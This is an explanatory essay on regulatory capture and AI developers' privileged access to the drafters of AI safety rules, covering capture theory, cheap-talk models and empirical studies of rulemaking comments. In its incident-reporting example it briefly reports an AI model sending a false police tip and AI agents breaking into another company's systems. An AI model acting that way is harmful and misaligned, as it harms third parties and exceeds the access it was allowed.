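# Developers' Privileged Access to the Drafters of AI Safety Rules, and the Risk of Capture

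## What are privileged access and regulatory capture?

Privileged access is contact with a rule's drafters that one group has and others affected by the rule lack. Regulatory capture occurs when an industry, through its own deliberate action, repeatedly or lastingly directs regulation away from the public interest and toward its own. Both ideas are relevant to AI safety because the people who write the rules need to know how advanced models behave, what a test costs and how quickly an engineer can trace a fault. The companies that build the models (here "developers"; EU law calls them "providers") have much of that knowledge, so drafters talk to them, often in private. Showing that those talks changed the rules requires different evidence from showing that they made the rules worse.

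"Drafter" here means anyone who writes the text of a rule, whether agency staff, appointed experts, or members of a standards committee. Legislatures leave many decisions to drafters. For example, a parliament can require developers to report serious incidents and leave drafters to decide what counts as serious and when the report is due.

### Three ways to write a safety rule

In the United States, agencies usually make rules through notice and comment. Under section 553 of the *Administrative Procedure Act*, as published by the National Archives, an agency first publishes a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The notice gives the agency's legal authority and either the proposed text or a description of the issues. Anyone may then submit written "data, views, or arguments". The Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking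 Process* (2026) puts the typical comment period at 30 days or more. The agency keeps the proposal and comments in a public docket. Its staff read the comments, revise the text if they see fit, and publish a final rule with a short statement of its basis and purpose and answers to the points commenters raised. The White House Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) reviews significant rules before the proposal and the final rule are published. It checks the cost-benefit analysis and the fit with the President's policy, and asks other agencies for their views. A court can later strike down a rule it finds arbitrary.

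An AI example is the *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed and opened for comment in September 2024. But agencies can skip the procedure for guidance, for military and foreign affairs, and where they find good cause. Much recent US work on AI takes the form of guidance. According to Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026), three federal agencies published voluntary practices in October 2026 for handling incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. The Act does not require a comment period for that kind of document.

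The EU drafted its Code of Practice differently. The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, sets broad duties for developers of general-purpose models, and the Code fills in the detail. The Code is voluntary, but developers that follow it can use it to show compliance with the Act. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission's AI Office appointed independent experts to chair four working groups with nearly 1,000 participants, who could comment in meetings or in writing within two weeks. The experts (13, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals) published successive drafts from November 2024 and finished in July 2025. Developers took part in the working groups alongside the other participants, but they also had their own workshops with the chairs in each drafting round because, the Commission explained, the Code was mainly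 addressed to them.

Private bodies have an even larger role in writing a harmonised standard. The Commission asks a European standards body, which is a private association, to write a technical standard. A committee of experts sent by national standards organisations drafts it. These experts often work for companies with a stake in the result, so a developer's employee can be one of the drafters. The national organisations comment and vote on the draft. Once the Commission cites the finished standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is legally presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers.

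### Forms of access

Written comments are the least direct form of access. Anyone can submit or read them, so they are not privileged, although writing a good one takes staff and time.

A private meeting gives a company more access. Its staff hear what worries the drafters and can answer on the spot, and nobody who disagrees is there to object. US lawyers call this kind of contact, made outside the public record, an ex parte contact. A closed workshop, like those for developers during the drafting of the Code, ranks here as closer access still because it is part of the drafting itself. The drafters convene such workshops repeatedly, each time to write the next version. One could argue that a workshop is the weaker form because more people are in the room.

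Seeing a draft early helps a company because officials can change a sentence more easily before they have published and defended it. A company that supplies text goes a step further, since it doesn't have to persuade the drafter to find suitable words, and a drafter short of time may keep the company's. A researcher can trace this form of access by matching the company's wording against the rule. A seat on the drafting body is the closest form of access, because the company's employee writes the text and argues for it.

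This order ranks access by how close it brings developers to the drafters, not by how much it affects the rules. One comment with decisive test data may change a rule more than a seat on a committee of a hundred.

### Stigler's thesis

The modern theory of capture starts with the economist George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). Stigler held that an industry usually obtains the regulation that governs it, which is then "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". The common view had been that governments regulate to protect the public. The state has a power to compel that no company has, and an industry with enough political strength will want to use it. Stigler listed four uses: direct subsidies, barriers against new competitors, restraints on substitute products, and fixed prices.

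An industry usually gains more from barriers to competition than from subsidies, because new entrants would share a subsidy. Stigler's example was the quota on oil imports, which cost American consumers about $5 billion a year. Refiners would have been just as satisfied with $2.5 billion in cash, except that they would have had to share it with every new entrant. Voters tolerate such schemes because studying and voting on every issue of this kind would take each of them far too much effort.

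Stigler's evidence came mostly from matching rules to interests. One test concerned the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks had begun to take freight from the railroads. Across 48 states, the limits for four-wheel trucks were looser where farmers owned more trucks, where rail hauls were longer (so that trucks threatened the railroads less) and where the roads were better. Together, the three factors accounted for about half of the variation. This is consistent with farmers and railroads pressing their legislators, but also, in part, with legislators worrying about their roads. Stigler was content to infer the purpose of rules from their results, and wrote a few years later that "the truly intended effects should be deduced from the actual effects".

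George Stigler's article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese note in their chapter on it, *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. But the idea has been associated with him ever since, as has the complaint that he claimed too much. A fiftieth-anniversary essay in ProMarket, an online magazine from the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, put overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses and cited its most famous line as proof.

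In Stigler's account, the danger of capture is too many rules that keep small rivals out, and some writers on AI share this fear. Dickinson argues in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) that new technology-specific laws will entrench the largest technology companies, which are well placed to shape them. Most of the AI policy experts interviewed by Wei, Ezell and colleagues for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024) worried instead that capture would lead to weak regulation or none. A usable definition of capture has to include both outcomes.

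### Carpenter and Moss's test

The definition at the head of this section follows that of Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, who require both intent and action on the industry's part. They thought that scholars and journalists diagnosed capture far too easily, and they asked anyone who alleges it to do three things:

- give an account of the public interest that is definite enough for others to prove wrong;
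- show that policy shifted away from that interest and toward the industry's;
- show that the industry acted, and meant to act, to bring the shift about, effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

This test is hard to pass. Stigler had pointed to the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not let a single new trunk airline start since its creation in 1938. Carpenter and Moss agree that the Board probably comes closer to passing than any other American case, but they still find proof of the third part elusive. They are just as strict with an 1892 letter that is a favourite of capture theorists. In it, the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the law behind the new railroad commission, because such a commission would take the railroads' view more and more as it got older. Carpenter and Moss point out that this is one interested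 party's prediction, which is not evidence that the commission went on to do so.

They also treat capture as a matter of degree. Capture is weak when an industry has reduced the good a rule does but the public is still better off with the rule than without it, and strong when the public would be better off with no rule or a new one. They call it "corrosive capture" when companies get rules loosened or left unenforced, and most of Wei and colleagues' interviewees had this kind in mind.

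### One deadline, three claims

Suppose a US agency proposes to make developers report serious AI incidents within 3 days. After the comment period closes, staff from one large developer meet the drafters in private. The final rule allows 15 days. Incident reporting is a current policy issue. Hoefer reports that in October 2026 a White House task force told developers that they must disclose incidents immediately, and that it put an official in charge of designing the process.

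The meeting shows that there was access. That access was privileged if others with a stake in the deadline, such as smaller developers or the police departments and hospitals that an incident might affect, could not get a similar meeting. This alone doesn't support any conclusion about the 15 days.

Calling the change influence requires showing that the deadline would have been different without the developer's input. The most useful evidence is the dates of the drafts. If an internal draft from the week before the meeting already had 15 days in it, the meeting did not produce the number. If the drafts had 3 days until the meeting and 15 the morning after, the evidence of influence is strong but not conclusive, since another agency might have asked for the same thing that week during OIRA's review. It also helps to know who else requested 15 days in the docket, what reasons the drafters gave,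 and whether any of those reasons appeared first in the developer's slides. If five developers all ask for 15 days, and the deadline would have been the same had any one of them not asked, then no single developer changed the rule, but the five together may well have. In that case, it is sensible to ask whether the group influenced the rule.

When a reporting deadline starts may also matter more than how many days it allows. In one incident in Hoefer's account, a model from the developer Anthropic sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October. A clock that starts with the event would have started in July, and one that starts with detection would have started about two months later. A developer that left the 3-day deadline alone but got the starting point changed would therefore have gained far more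 than 12 days. Thresholds can matter even more, because no deadline applies to an incident that nobody has to report. When OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Californian officials said that the incident fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026).

Even if the evidence for influence holds up, showing capture requires more, starting with a standard for the public interest. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests the purpose of the statute that the agency is carrying out as one possible standard. If Congress wanted early warnings so that other developers could guard against the same failure, then allowing 15 days is a step away from the public interest. If it wanted thorough reports to learn from, 15 days might be a step toward it, because engineers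 need time to reconstruct what an agent did and why. People who know the field disagree about such purposes. Wei and colleagues' interviewees named 14 different goals for AI regulation, and only preventing harm came up in most of the interviews.

Carpenter and Moss's definition also requires intent, meaning that the industry must knowingly push the rule away from the public interest. A developer that sincerely believes slower reports would be better is not doing that. Outsiders rarely know what a company believes, but they can sometimes see what it turned down. If the drafters had offered a brief notice at 3 days and a full report at 15, and the developer had fought that too, its concern for the quality of reports would be hard to believe. The definition also refers to regulation that moves "consistently or repeatedly", so one deadline in one rule is not enough, though a series of such changes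 to the threshold, the starting point and the penalties might be.

Wei and colleagues define capture more loosely, as an outcome against the public interest that results from industry influence. Their definition requires no separate proof of intent, so the 15-day rule could meet it more easily. Carpenter and Moss concede that the stricter test will miss some real cases, but they accept this because they think false alarms are more common. The stricter test seems better for AI policy, where most of the rules are new and the companies' motives mostly have to be guessed, provided nobody takes a failure to prove capture as proof that the rule is sound.

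### Why a match proves neither influence nor capture

Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, repeat Carpenter's warning that agreement between a final rule and a developer's requests does not by itself establish capture. It does not establish influence either, because drafters may have reached the same view from other evidence or from another group's comment. Companies also tend to ask for what they expect to get, in which case the coming rule shapes the request. Even a bad rule that suits the industry may have a cause other than capture. The Regulatory Review's *The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture* lists laziness, shortsightedness and incompetence.

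The economist Roger Noll raised a deeper problem in a passage that Carpenter and Moss quote. Every rule leaves somebody better off, so anyone who looks for winners will find them. If the agency in the example had kept its 3-day deadline, a small developer could have complained that only large developers with staff on call around the clock can meet it, and that they wanted it that way. That would be capture as Stigler described it. With a 15-day deadline, a safety group can allege corrosive capture. Either accusation can be based on the text of the rule alone, without any evidence of what happened in the meeting.

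A mismatch between a developer's request and the final rule also proves little about the developer's influence. The developer may have asked for 60 days in the hope of getting 15. Or the developer may have talked the drafters out of cutting the deadline to 24 hours. The final rule would then keep the proposed 3 days, and comparing it with the proposal would show no change.

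## Why do drafters give developers special access, and how can it change a rule?

Drafters meet developers mainly because developers know things that drafters need to know to write a workable rule. Suppose a draft rule makes developers repeat a set of safety tests every time they change a model. Whether this is sensible depends on how often engineers change the model, which changes alter its behaviour, and how long the tests take. If engineers change the model daily and the tests take six weeks, nobody can obey the rule, and the agency will end up granting exemptions or overlooking violations. An outsider can test a released model but usually can't see the versions under development or what the tests cost the developer.

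American administrative law has assumed this kind of dependence from the start. *Rulemaking in the Shade* (Wagner, Barnes and Peters, 2011), a study of air pollution rules, quotes the government report that helped make the case for the Administrative Procedure Act. The report called participation by affected groups "essential in order to permit administrative agencies to inform themselves". Wei and colleagues worry about capture, but they also call some industry participation inevitable and desirable. It gives regulators technical expertise and information about what companies are doing, both of which Wei and colleagues consider especially important in AI.

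Drafters also have good reasons to hold some meetings with developers in private. A developer won't describe an unfixed security weakness in a public docket, where attackers could read about it, and a drafter can learn more by asking a follow-up question than by reading a prepared comment. But these reasons don't justify excluding other people from meetings where nobody discusses a secret.

### How access changes the text

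The simplest way for a developer to influence a drafter in a meeting is to choose which evidence to show. A developer that has run ten trials of a proposed safeguard can present only the three in which it slowed the model down, and every number it shows will be true. Wei and colleagues call this information management. They distinguish it from agenda-setting, in which companies steer officials toward some problems and away from others. A drafter who hears a lot about terrorists misusing models, and very little about accidents at the developer's own offices, may write a long chapter on misuse and only a paragraph on accidents.

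Developers can also change a rule without changing anybody's mind. In *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, Hall and Deardorff (2006) argue that lobbyists in the US Congress give their allies free research, political intelligence and labour. A legislator cares about many issues but has staff time for only a few. When a lobbyist does the work on one of them, pursuing it takes less staff time, so the legislator does more about it. This would explain why lobbyists spend most of their effort on legislators who already agree with them, which makes little sense if they are trying to persuade legislators or buy votes. One study the paper cites implied that farm groups could buy a vote on the 1985 farm bill for about $180 in extra contributions, which seems too low.

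The theory needs some adjustment to fit rulemaking, because legislators choose what to work on, whereas a drafter usually has to finish the whole rule. But drafters are also short of time. A drafter might want an incident-reporting rule to have both a precise definition of "incident" and good protection for employees who report one. If a developer sends three pages of carefully worked text on the definition and nobody sends anything on employees, the final rule may then contain an excellent definition and one vague sentence about employees. The drafter can sincerely say that the developer never changed their mind, but the developer still influenced the rule, which would have been different without the three pages. A safety group could offer the same help if it had lawyers and engineers to spare.

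A company can gain control of a rule by sending the agency far more material than the company needs to make its point, as Wagner (2010) described in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*. US agencies must consider all the comments they receive, and the law gives commenters almost no reason to be brief. Over the life of one rule, the staff may face letters, calls, meetings, follow-up memos, formal comments, petitions for reconsideration and notices of appeal. Groups with less money can't afford to keep reading, so they drop out, and the agency loses the people who would have told it which material to ignore. Wagner studied pollution rules and expected the problem to be worst where the issues are technical and hard to explain to donors and journalists. A rule on how to evaluate AI models seems to fit that description.

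Information capture can happen even when officials are determined to resist it and, as Wagner notes, companies aren't trying to manipulate anyone. Unintended information capture would not count as capture under Carpenter and Moss's test, which requires intent, but the resulting rule could be just as lopsided. Much information capture also happens in the public docket, without private meetings.

A drafter may come to share the developers' outlook. Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, argued that regulators respond to more than evidence and self-interest. They more readily accept a position from people they see as part of their own group, people of higher status, and people they know socially. Kwak's examples come from American finance in the years before the crash. In 2003 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, proposed two rules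 that would override more state law. It received over 2,700 comment letters, and the vast majority of those that weren't form letters opposed the rules. The agency made some changes but kept the core of the rules. The Securities and Exchange Commission let the major investment banks calculate their capital with their own models, in exchange for oversight powers that it hardly used.

Kwak admits that cases like these are hard to prove. There were plausible arguments for deregulation at the time, and a bad outcome doesn't show that a decision was bad when officials made it. In *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture* (2013), a blog post about the chapter, Kwak wrote that the hard part had been telling cultural capture from "plain old ideology". The same difficulty would arise with a drafter who used to work for a developer, who may side with the developer out of loyalty to old colleagues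 or because the job taught them something true. Nobody could tell which from a single meeting, so this is probably the hardest of the routes to test.

When a code is voluntary, developers can also influence it by threatening not to sign. Wei and colleagues list private threats as one way that companies influence policy, but set them aside as less relevant to the United States. Threats matter more for a document like the EU's Code of Practice, because its drafters want both a strict text and many signatures and may not be able to have both. Suppose ten developers are considering a code. A strict version would cut risk by 10 units at each developer that signs, but only four say they would sign it. A softer version would cut risk by 6 units at each, and nine would sign. The strict code would then remove 40 units in total and the softer one 54, so a well-informed drafter who cares only about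 safety would choose the softer one.

The five reluctant developers may be bluffing. If all nine would have signed the strict code, it would have removed 90 units, and the drafter gave up 36 of them for nothing. Bluffing is easier in a private meeting, because a developer that later backs down has no public statement to retract. A developer that doesn't sign the EU's Code still has to comply with the AI Act and show it in some other way, so its threat to refuse is less believable if the other way is expensive.

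### When developers want stricter rules

A developer may also use its access to ask for a stronger rule. A requirement to spend $20 million on testing before each release would equal 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with $10 billion and 40% for a start-up with $50 million. If the start-up gives up, and its customers are worth more than $20 million to the large company, the large company gains from the rule overall. Economists call this raising rivals' costs, and it is a version of the barriers to entry that Stigler described. Wei and colleagues list such barriers among the possible outcomes of capture, along with product standards that favour particular companies. A developer may be able to raise its rivals' costs most cheaply by persuading drafters to require a test it already runs, because its own costs stay the same while its rivals have to build the test from scratch.

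The stricter rule may still be right. If the $20 million test catches dangerous models, perhaps a company that can't afford the test shouldn't release a model. A developer's support for regulation is therefore weak evidence about its motives. An accusation of capture by a company that opposes the rule is weak evidence too. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some corporate accusers because the accusation seems to serve their own interests. A drafter needs to know which way a developer's interests differ from the public's, and by how much.

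### What biased advice is worth

Economists have a standard model of the size of that difference and its effects. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, asked what a decision-maker can learn from an expert who knows more but wants something different. The expert sends a message, and the decision-maker then acts. The message is called "cheap talk" when sending it doesn't directly affect either side's payoff and the decision-maker can't check it. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4* of a graduate course at MIT, works through a version that is easy to solve by hand and fits a meeting between a drafter and a developer.

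Let the right strictness of a rule be a number θ, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. For concreteness, 0 could stand for no outside testing before a release and 1 for a hundred days of it. The developer knows θ and the drafter doesn't. The drafter chooses a strictness a and suffers a loss of (a − θ)², so an error twice as large is four times as bad. The developer would like the rule to be laxer than it should be by a constant b, and its loss is (a − (θ − b))². Both sides know b. (Wolitzky's expert wants more than the right amount, so the numbers here are the mirror image.)

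If b = 0.1, the developer always wants ten days less testing than is right, so no exact figure it reports is credible. If the drafter believed every report, the developer would say 50 days when the right number was 60. If the drafter expected this and added ten days back, the developer would say 40, and so on.

The drafter can believe a vaguer statement. Suppose the developer says only whether θ is below or above 0.7, and the drafter then picks the middle of that range, which is 0.35 for "below" and 0.85 for "above". If θ is exactly 0.7, the developer's ideal is 0.6, which is equally far from both, so it has no preference between them. If θ is 0.6, its ideal is 0.5 and it prefers 0.35. If θ is 0.8, its ideal is 0.7 and it prefers 0.85. In each case the developer does best by telling the truth, so the drafter can safely believe it. Crawford and Sobel proved that equilibrium communication always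 has this form, in which the expert divides the range into intervals and in effect reveals only which one contains the answer.

With two intervals, the dividing point is at 0.5 + 2b. An equilibrium with three intervals exists only if b is below 1/12, or about 0.083, so two is the most possible at b = 0.1. There is always an equilibrium in which the drafter ignores everything the developer says, but Crawford and Sobel thought it natural to focus on the most informative one.

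The drafter's expected loss depends on the lengths of the intervals. If the drafter guesses the middle of an interval of length L, the average squared error is L²/12, and θ falls in that interval with probability L. For intervals of 0.7 and 0.3, the expected loss is therefore (0.7³ + 0.3³)/12, or about 0.031. Without advice, the drafter would choose 0.5 and expect to lose 1/12, or about 0.083. If the drafter simply adopts the rule the developer wants, the error is always b, so the loss is b², which is only 0.01.

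At b = 0.3 the dividing point would be at 1.1, which is outside the range, so the developer can't say anything useful that the drafter should believe. The same is true whenever b is at least 0.25. At b = 0.3, adopting the developer's wish gives the drafter a loss of 0.09, more than the loss from ignoring the developer altogether.

| Drafter's expected loss | b = 0.1 | b = 0.2 | b = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
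| Ignores the developer | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Listens, knowing the bias | 0.031 | 0.061 | 0.083 |
| Adopts the developer's wish | 0.010 | 0.040 | 0.090 |

When the bias is small, a drafter does better by copying the developer's text than by listening to the developer sceptically, because a developer that expects scepticism gives only vague answers, while one that will get its way uses everything it knows. This holds until b reaches 0.25, and copying still beats ignoring the developer until about 0.29. This is probably the best theoretical argument for letting developers write parts of a rule. It is uncomfortable because copying looks the most like capture, yet at b = 0.1 it has the smallest loss to the public. At that bias, a drafter who listens sceptically gets the strictness right on average, because the choices of 0.35 and 0.85 average out to 0.5. The developer's bias makes those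 rules less accurate but no laxer overall, whereas copying makes every rule too lax by 0.1.

That result depends on the model's assumption that a rule that is too strict does exactly as much harm as one that is too lax by the same amount. If lax safety rules can lead to disasters and strict ones only to delays, a consistent error of 0.1 on the lax side does more harm than the table shows.

The model also assumes that the drafter knows b. Real drafters have to guess it, and may not even know its direction, because a developer may want to raise its rivals' costs. A drafter who copies a developer's text believing that b is 0.1 will do worse than with no advice if b is really 0.3. The model leaves out free labour, overload and threats, which can change a rule even when the drafter knows θ.

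The least realistic assumption seems to be that nobody can check developers' claims, since developers have test results, logs and invoices. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides most earlier theory into cheap talk and models of verifiable information, in which the expert can withhold evidence but not lie. Withholding is riskier when the drafter knows what evidence exists. If a developer reports three trials, a drafter who knows it ran ten can ask for the other seven and take a refusal as a bad sign. Even when lying is possible, it can hurt the developer, for example if it will meet the same officials again next year.

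Developers also have reasons to want checkable evidence. In the example with b = 0.1, the developer's expected loss is 0.041 when the drafter listens sceptically, but it would be 0.01 if the drafter knew the truth and set the right rule. Because the drafter knows the developer is biased, it sometimes sets a rule that is much too strict even by the public's standard, such as 0.35 when the right answer is 0.05.

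### Adding a second expert

A drafter who can't check a developer's claims can ask somebody else. Krishna and Morgan (2001), in *A Model of Expertise*, studied a decision-maker who consults two experts one after the other. They found that consulting both never helps if the experts are biased in the same direction, but always helps if they are biased in opposite directions. In the second case, the decision-maker may even learn the whole truth if the experts can rebut each other in a longer debate. On this account, a drafter gains little by meeting five developers instead of one if they all want a laxer rule. Meeting a group that wants a stricter rule than is right would help more, especially if each side could answer the other.

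The order of the conversations matters. Wolitzky describes a different arrangement, in which both experts report at the same time and the decision-maker responds to any disagreement with an extreme choice that both dislike. In theory, this can get the truth even from two experts with the same kind of bias, as long as the range of possible answers is large compared with their biases. It would be a risky way to write a safety rule, because developers might honestly disagree when their models differ, and they could also agree on a false story beforehand.

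Most rules also involve more than one choice, which helps the drafter. Battaglini (2002), in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, proved that a decision-maker who consults more than one expert on a problem with several dimensions can generally learn everything they know, however large the conflict of interest. Roughly, the decision-maker relies on each expert for the combination of questions on which that expert has nothing to gain from misleading. A developer might care a great deal about the total cost of testing but hardly at all about which risks the tests cover for a given budget. The drafter could then trust the developer's advice on how to divide the budget and ask a safety group how large the budget should be.

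These results assume that the second expert also knows the answer. A safety group may have the opposite bias and good engineers, but it can't contradict a developer about trials it has never seen. Inviting the group to the meeting will help much less if the developer keeps its trial results confidential.

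## Whose written comments change final rules?

Groups that drafters never invite to a meeting can still respond to developers by filing written comments, but how much this helps depends on whose comments agencies act on. Most large American studies since 2006 have found that final rules match the comments of businesses and wealthy organisations more closely than those of other commenters. The studies differ on the size of this advantage, partly because they measure different things, and none establishes how much of it the comments caused.

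### The search for a business advantage

The early studies found little cause for concern. Golden (1998) read the comments on 11 rules from three agencies, covering the environment, road safety and housing. Businesses wrote most of the comments on the environmental and road safety rules, but Golden found no undue business influence. When commenters disagreed, the agencies tended to side with those who supported the proposal. Balla (1998) studied the fees that Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, pays doctors. Congress had intended a new fee schedule to help family doctors, and one theory held that comment procedures exist to protect the groups Congress favours. Balla did not find that the agency listened more to those doctors. Both studies were narrow, and Balla compared doctors only with other doctors, so neither shows how businesses fare in general.

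*A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006) examined over 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001 and reached a different conclusion. It found that business commenters had an important influence on final rules and that other commenters did not. Business influence also grew as businesses made up a larger share of commenters.

Studies of this kind rely on hand coding. Someone reads each comment, notes whether its author wants more regulation or less, and checks which way the agency moved between the proposal and the final rule. A person can understand a comment that a computer would misread, but reading is slow, so the samples are small. A single scale from "less" to "more" also works poorly when a rule becomes stricter about record-keeping but laxer about deadlines, because the coder has to decide which change matters more. Of the 21 environmental rules covered in the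 GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Are Agencies Responsive To Mass Comment Campaigns?* (2019), 18 changed in more than one direction.

Agencies also grant some kinds of requests much more readily than others. Shapiro's *When Will They Listen?* found that agencies made changes on 42% of the issues that commenters raised about economically important rules. Commenters who only wanted clearer language got a change more than half the time, while those who wanted a different policy succeeded significantly less often. A company that asks for ten clarifications and one exemption could therefore have a high success rate without getting the exemption it cared about.

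*Assessing Inter-Institutional Attention to and Influence on Government Regulations* (Yackee, 2006) examined 40 rules and 1,444 comments from interest groups. It found that attention from Congress limited the groups' influence, but attention from the President did not.

### Equal success rates can hide unequal results

Suppose business groups ask for 200 changes to a set of rules and get 40, while civil society groups ask for 50 and get 10. Each side gets 20% of what it asked for, so a researcher who compares success rates will find no bias. But 80% of the agency's 50 changes favour business.

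Both descriptions are correct. The agency may have judged every request by the same standard, but the rules still moved mostly toward the side that could afford to write more requests. Even if the agency had granted civil society's requests at twice the rate, business would still have gotten 40 of the 60 changes.

A success rate also depends on what a group asks for. If business had left out 150 of its 160 unsuccessful requests, its success rate would have been 80%, with the same 40 changes. Neither the rate nor the share reflects how important each change is. If one of civil society's ten changes lowered the threshold for reporting an incident, it could matter more than all 40 of business's changes.

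The number of requests does seem to be a large part of the inequality. In *Inequality in Agency Rulemaking*, Carpenter, Dagonel and colleagues (2024) studied the rules that followed the Dodd-Frank Act, the American financial reform of 2010. (This is the Carpenter of Carpenter and Moss's test for capture.) Wealthier organisations were more likely to comment, both within and between types of organisation. For-profit banks commented more than non-profit ones such as credit unions.

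Fan and Yao (2026), in *Who Gets Heeded?*, also locate the inequality in who comments on which rules. They broke 36 rulemakings by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) into individual obligations, such as a duty to monitor a pollutant, and used a language model to match 70,075 comments to them. Organisations and individuals appeared to comment on different kinds of rules, which the EPA revised differently. Among revised obligations with at least five commenters, organisations were the majority of commenters on 87% of those where the EPA only polished the wording, but on 57% of those where it changed what companies had to do. A simple theory of business dominance would predict the opposite, but this evidence is weak because it depends on only 15 obligations with polished wording, and Fan and Yao had to guess from each comment's title whether an organisation had sent it. The pattern was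 also too uncertain to confirm within a single rulemaking.

### Following the words

Computers can compare far more comments with rules than people can. One method looks for text reuse, passages that appear in both a comment and the final document but not in the proposal. Carpenter and colleagues built a dataset of all 264,709 comments on proposed Dodd-Frank rules, from 239 rulemakings at seven agencies, and identified over 6,000 organisations among the commenters. Text from wealthier organisations was more likely to appear in the preambles of the final rules. Organisations with more members did no better.

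The Regulatory Review's *When Money Talks, Agencies Listen* suggests that money helps companies influence rules mainly by paying for expertise. It reports that companies worth more than $10 billion submitted comments with around 1,000 technical terms, compared with about 100 for smaller companies. For each legal citation in a comment, about 14 more of the comment's words appeared in the final rule. Campaign donations and total lobbying spending explained little of the link between wealth and success in changing rules.

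The main weakness is that a preamble explains the rule but is not binding. An agency that repeats a bank's argument at length to reject it would raise the bank's score. This may be why earlier studies of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, seem to conflict. As Carpenter and colleagues recount, Ban and You (2019) found that the SEC appeared more likely to cite organisations by name if they put more resources into lobbying. Rashin (2020) examined whether commenters secured policy changes and found no apparent effect of resources. Both could be right if resources help commenters get attention more reliably than they help them change policy.

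Comparing the text of comments can also reveal allies that a drafter would think were independent. In *Hall of Mirrors*, Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2021) studied non-profits that receive corporate donations. After receiving money from a company, a non-profit was more likely to comment on the same rules as the company, and their comments tended to be similar. When a company's recent grantees had also commented, the agency's discussion of the final rule was closer to the company's own comment.

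This is a problem for a drafter who consults a second expert to hear an opposing view. In the example above, if four of civil society's ten successful requests came from groups repeating what a corporate donor wanted, business would really have had 44 of the 50 changes, or 88%. An innocent explanation is that companies give money to groups that already agree with them. The donation may then pay for a comment that the group sincerely believes but couldn't otherwise have afforded to write. That would be the same kind of subsidy Hall and Deardorff described in Congress, and the drafter would still hear that view more often than its popularity warrants.

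*DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) searched final rules for wording taken from comments. Its dataset holds 42.3 million comments and 22,400 final rules from 44 agencies between 2016 and 2026. A language model compared the texts in a sample of 1,000 pairs, each matching a comment with a related provision that the agency had changed or added after the proposal. The model judged that the rule took wording directly from 10.8% of the comments on changed provisions and 26% of those on added ones. A human checker agreed with 80% of these labels. The rate for all comments would be lower, because the sample left out provisions that stayed the same, which can't have taken anything from a comment.

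One of the strongest examples also shows the limits of the method. The Federal Aviation Administration proposed a restricted area of airspace for intermittent use on weekdays. A commenter objected that the area would be active on fewer than 36 days a year, so a temporary flight restriction would be more suitable. The final rule kept the restricted area but limited its use to 36 days a year, so it included the commenter's number without granting the main request. The match also doesn't show that the number originated with the commenter, who may have taken it from the agency's own plans.

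### Following the citations

When the SEC issues a final rule, it discusses each provision, with footnotes citing the letters for and against each change. In *Comments that Count*, Du, Huang and colleagues (2026) used those footnotes to connect letters to changes. They collected 6,621 letters on 25 corporate governance rules that the SEC completed between 2007 and 2023. With a language model and manual checks, they separated 49 material changes, such as dropping a provision or moving a threshold, from 100 minor ones. They also classified each letter and each material change by whether it favoured managers or shareholders.

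Listed companies sent 327 of the letters, and 96% of those favoured managers. The SEC cited 61% of the companies' letters, compared with under 7% of those from individuals. For each letter, the researchers counted the material changes in its favour and subtracted those against it. Letters from companies scored 0.354 higher than letters from academics, a difference of about three-quarters of a standard deviation. The difference was 0.340 in the 2025 version that the researchers summarised in *How Corporate Lobbying Can Undermine Governance Rulemaking*, so the later revision hardly changed it.

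The companies' advantage remained when the researchers controlled for the letters' length and for their sophistication, as scored by a language model. The researchers suggest that the SEC may give more weight to companies because they can afford to challenge a rule in court. Few commenters openly threaten to do so. Libgober and Rashin (2023), in *What Public Comments During Rulemaking Do (and Why)*, hand-coded 300 comments on 30 financial rules and found that 80% contained only information, and that richer organisations were no more likely to make threats than poorer ones. This is compatible with the researchers' suggestion, because the SEC can know which companies have lawyers without reading a threat in a letter.

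Citations to comments can greatly overstate the comments' influence. *Hearing, Not Heeding* (Love, 2026) tracked changes in the binding text of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023. According to Fan and Yao and to Tran and colleagues, about two-thirds of the citations to comments came with no responsive change. Counting each citation as a success would therefore give about three times as many successes as there were changes.

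Du and colleagues avoid most of this problem by counting only citations attached to material changes. Their measure still counts every cited letter that asked for a change as a success. If a footnote lists ten companies that asked for the change, all ten letters count, although the SEC might have made it with only one of them, or none.

### What share prices add

Du and colleagues also tried to find out whether the changes did harm. Investors should have welcomed the companies' success if the companies had used their expertise to improve the rules for their owners, and been disappointed if managers had used the company's name to protect themselves from oversight.

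The SEC cited some of the companies' letters favouring managers in connection with a material change that favoured managers. Over the three days around the release of the final rule, the shares of the companies that wrote those letters fell by 0.718% relative to the market, while the shares of the other companies that had sent letters favouring managers rose by 0.676%. The gap is 1.394 percentage points, or about $139 million for a company worth $10 billion.

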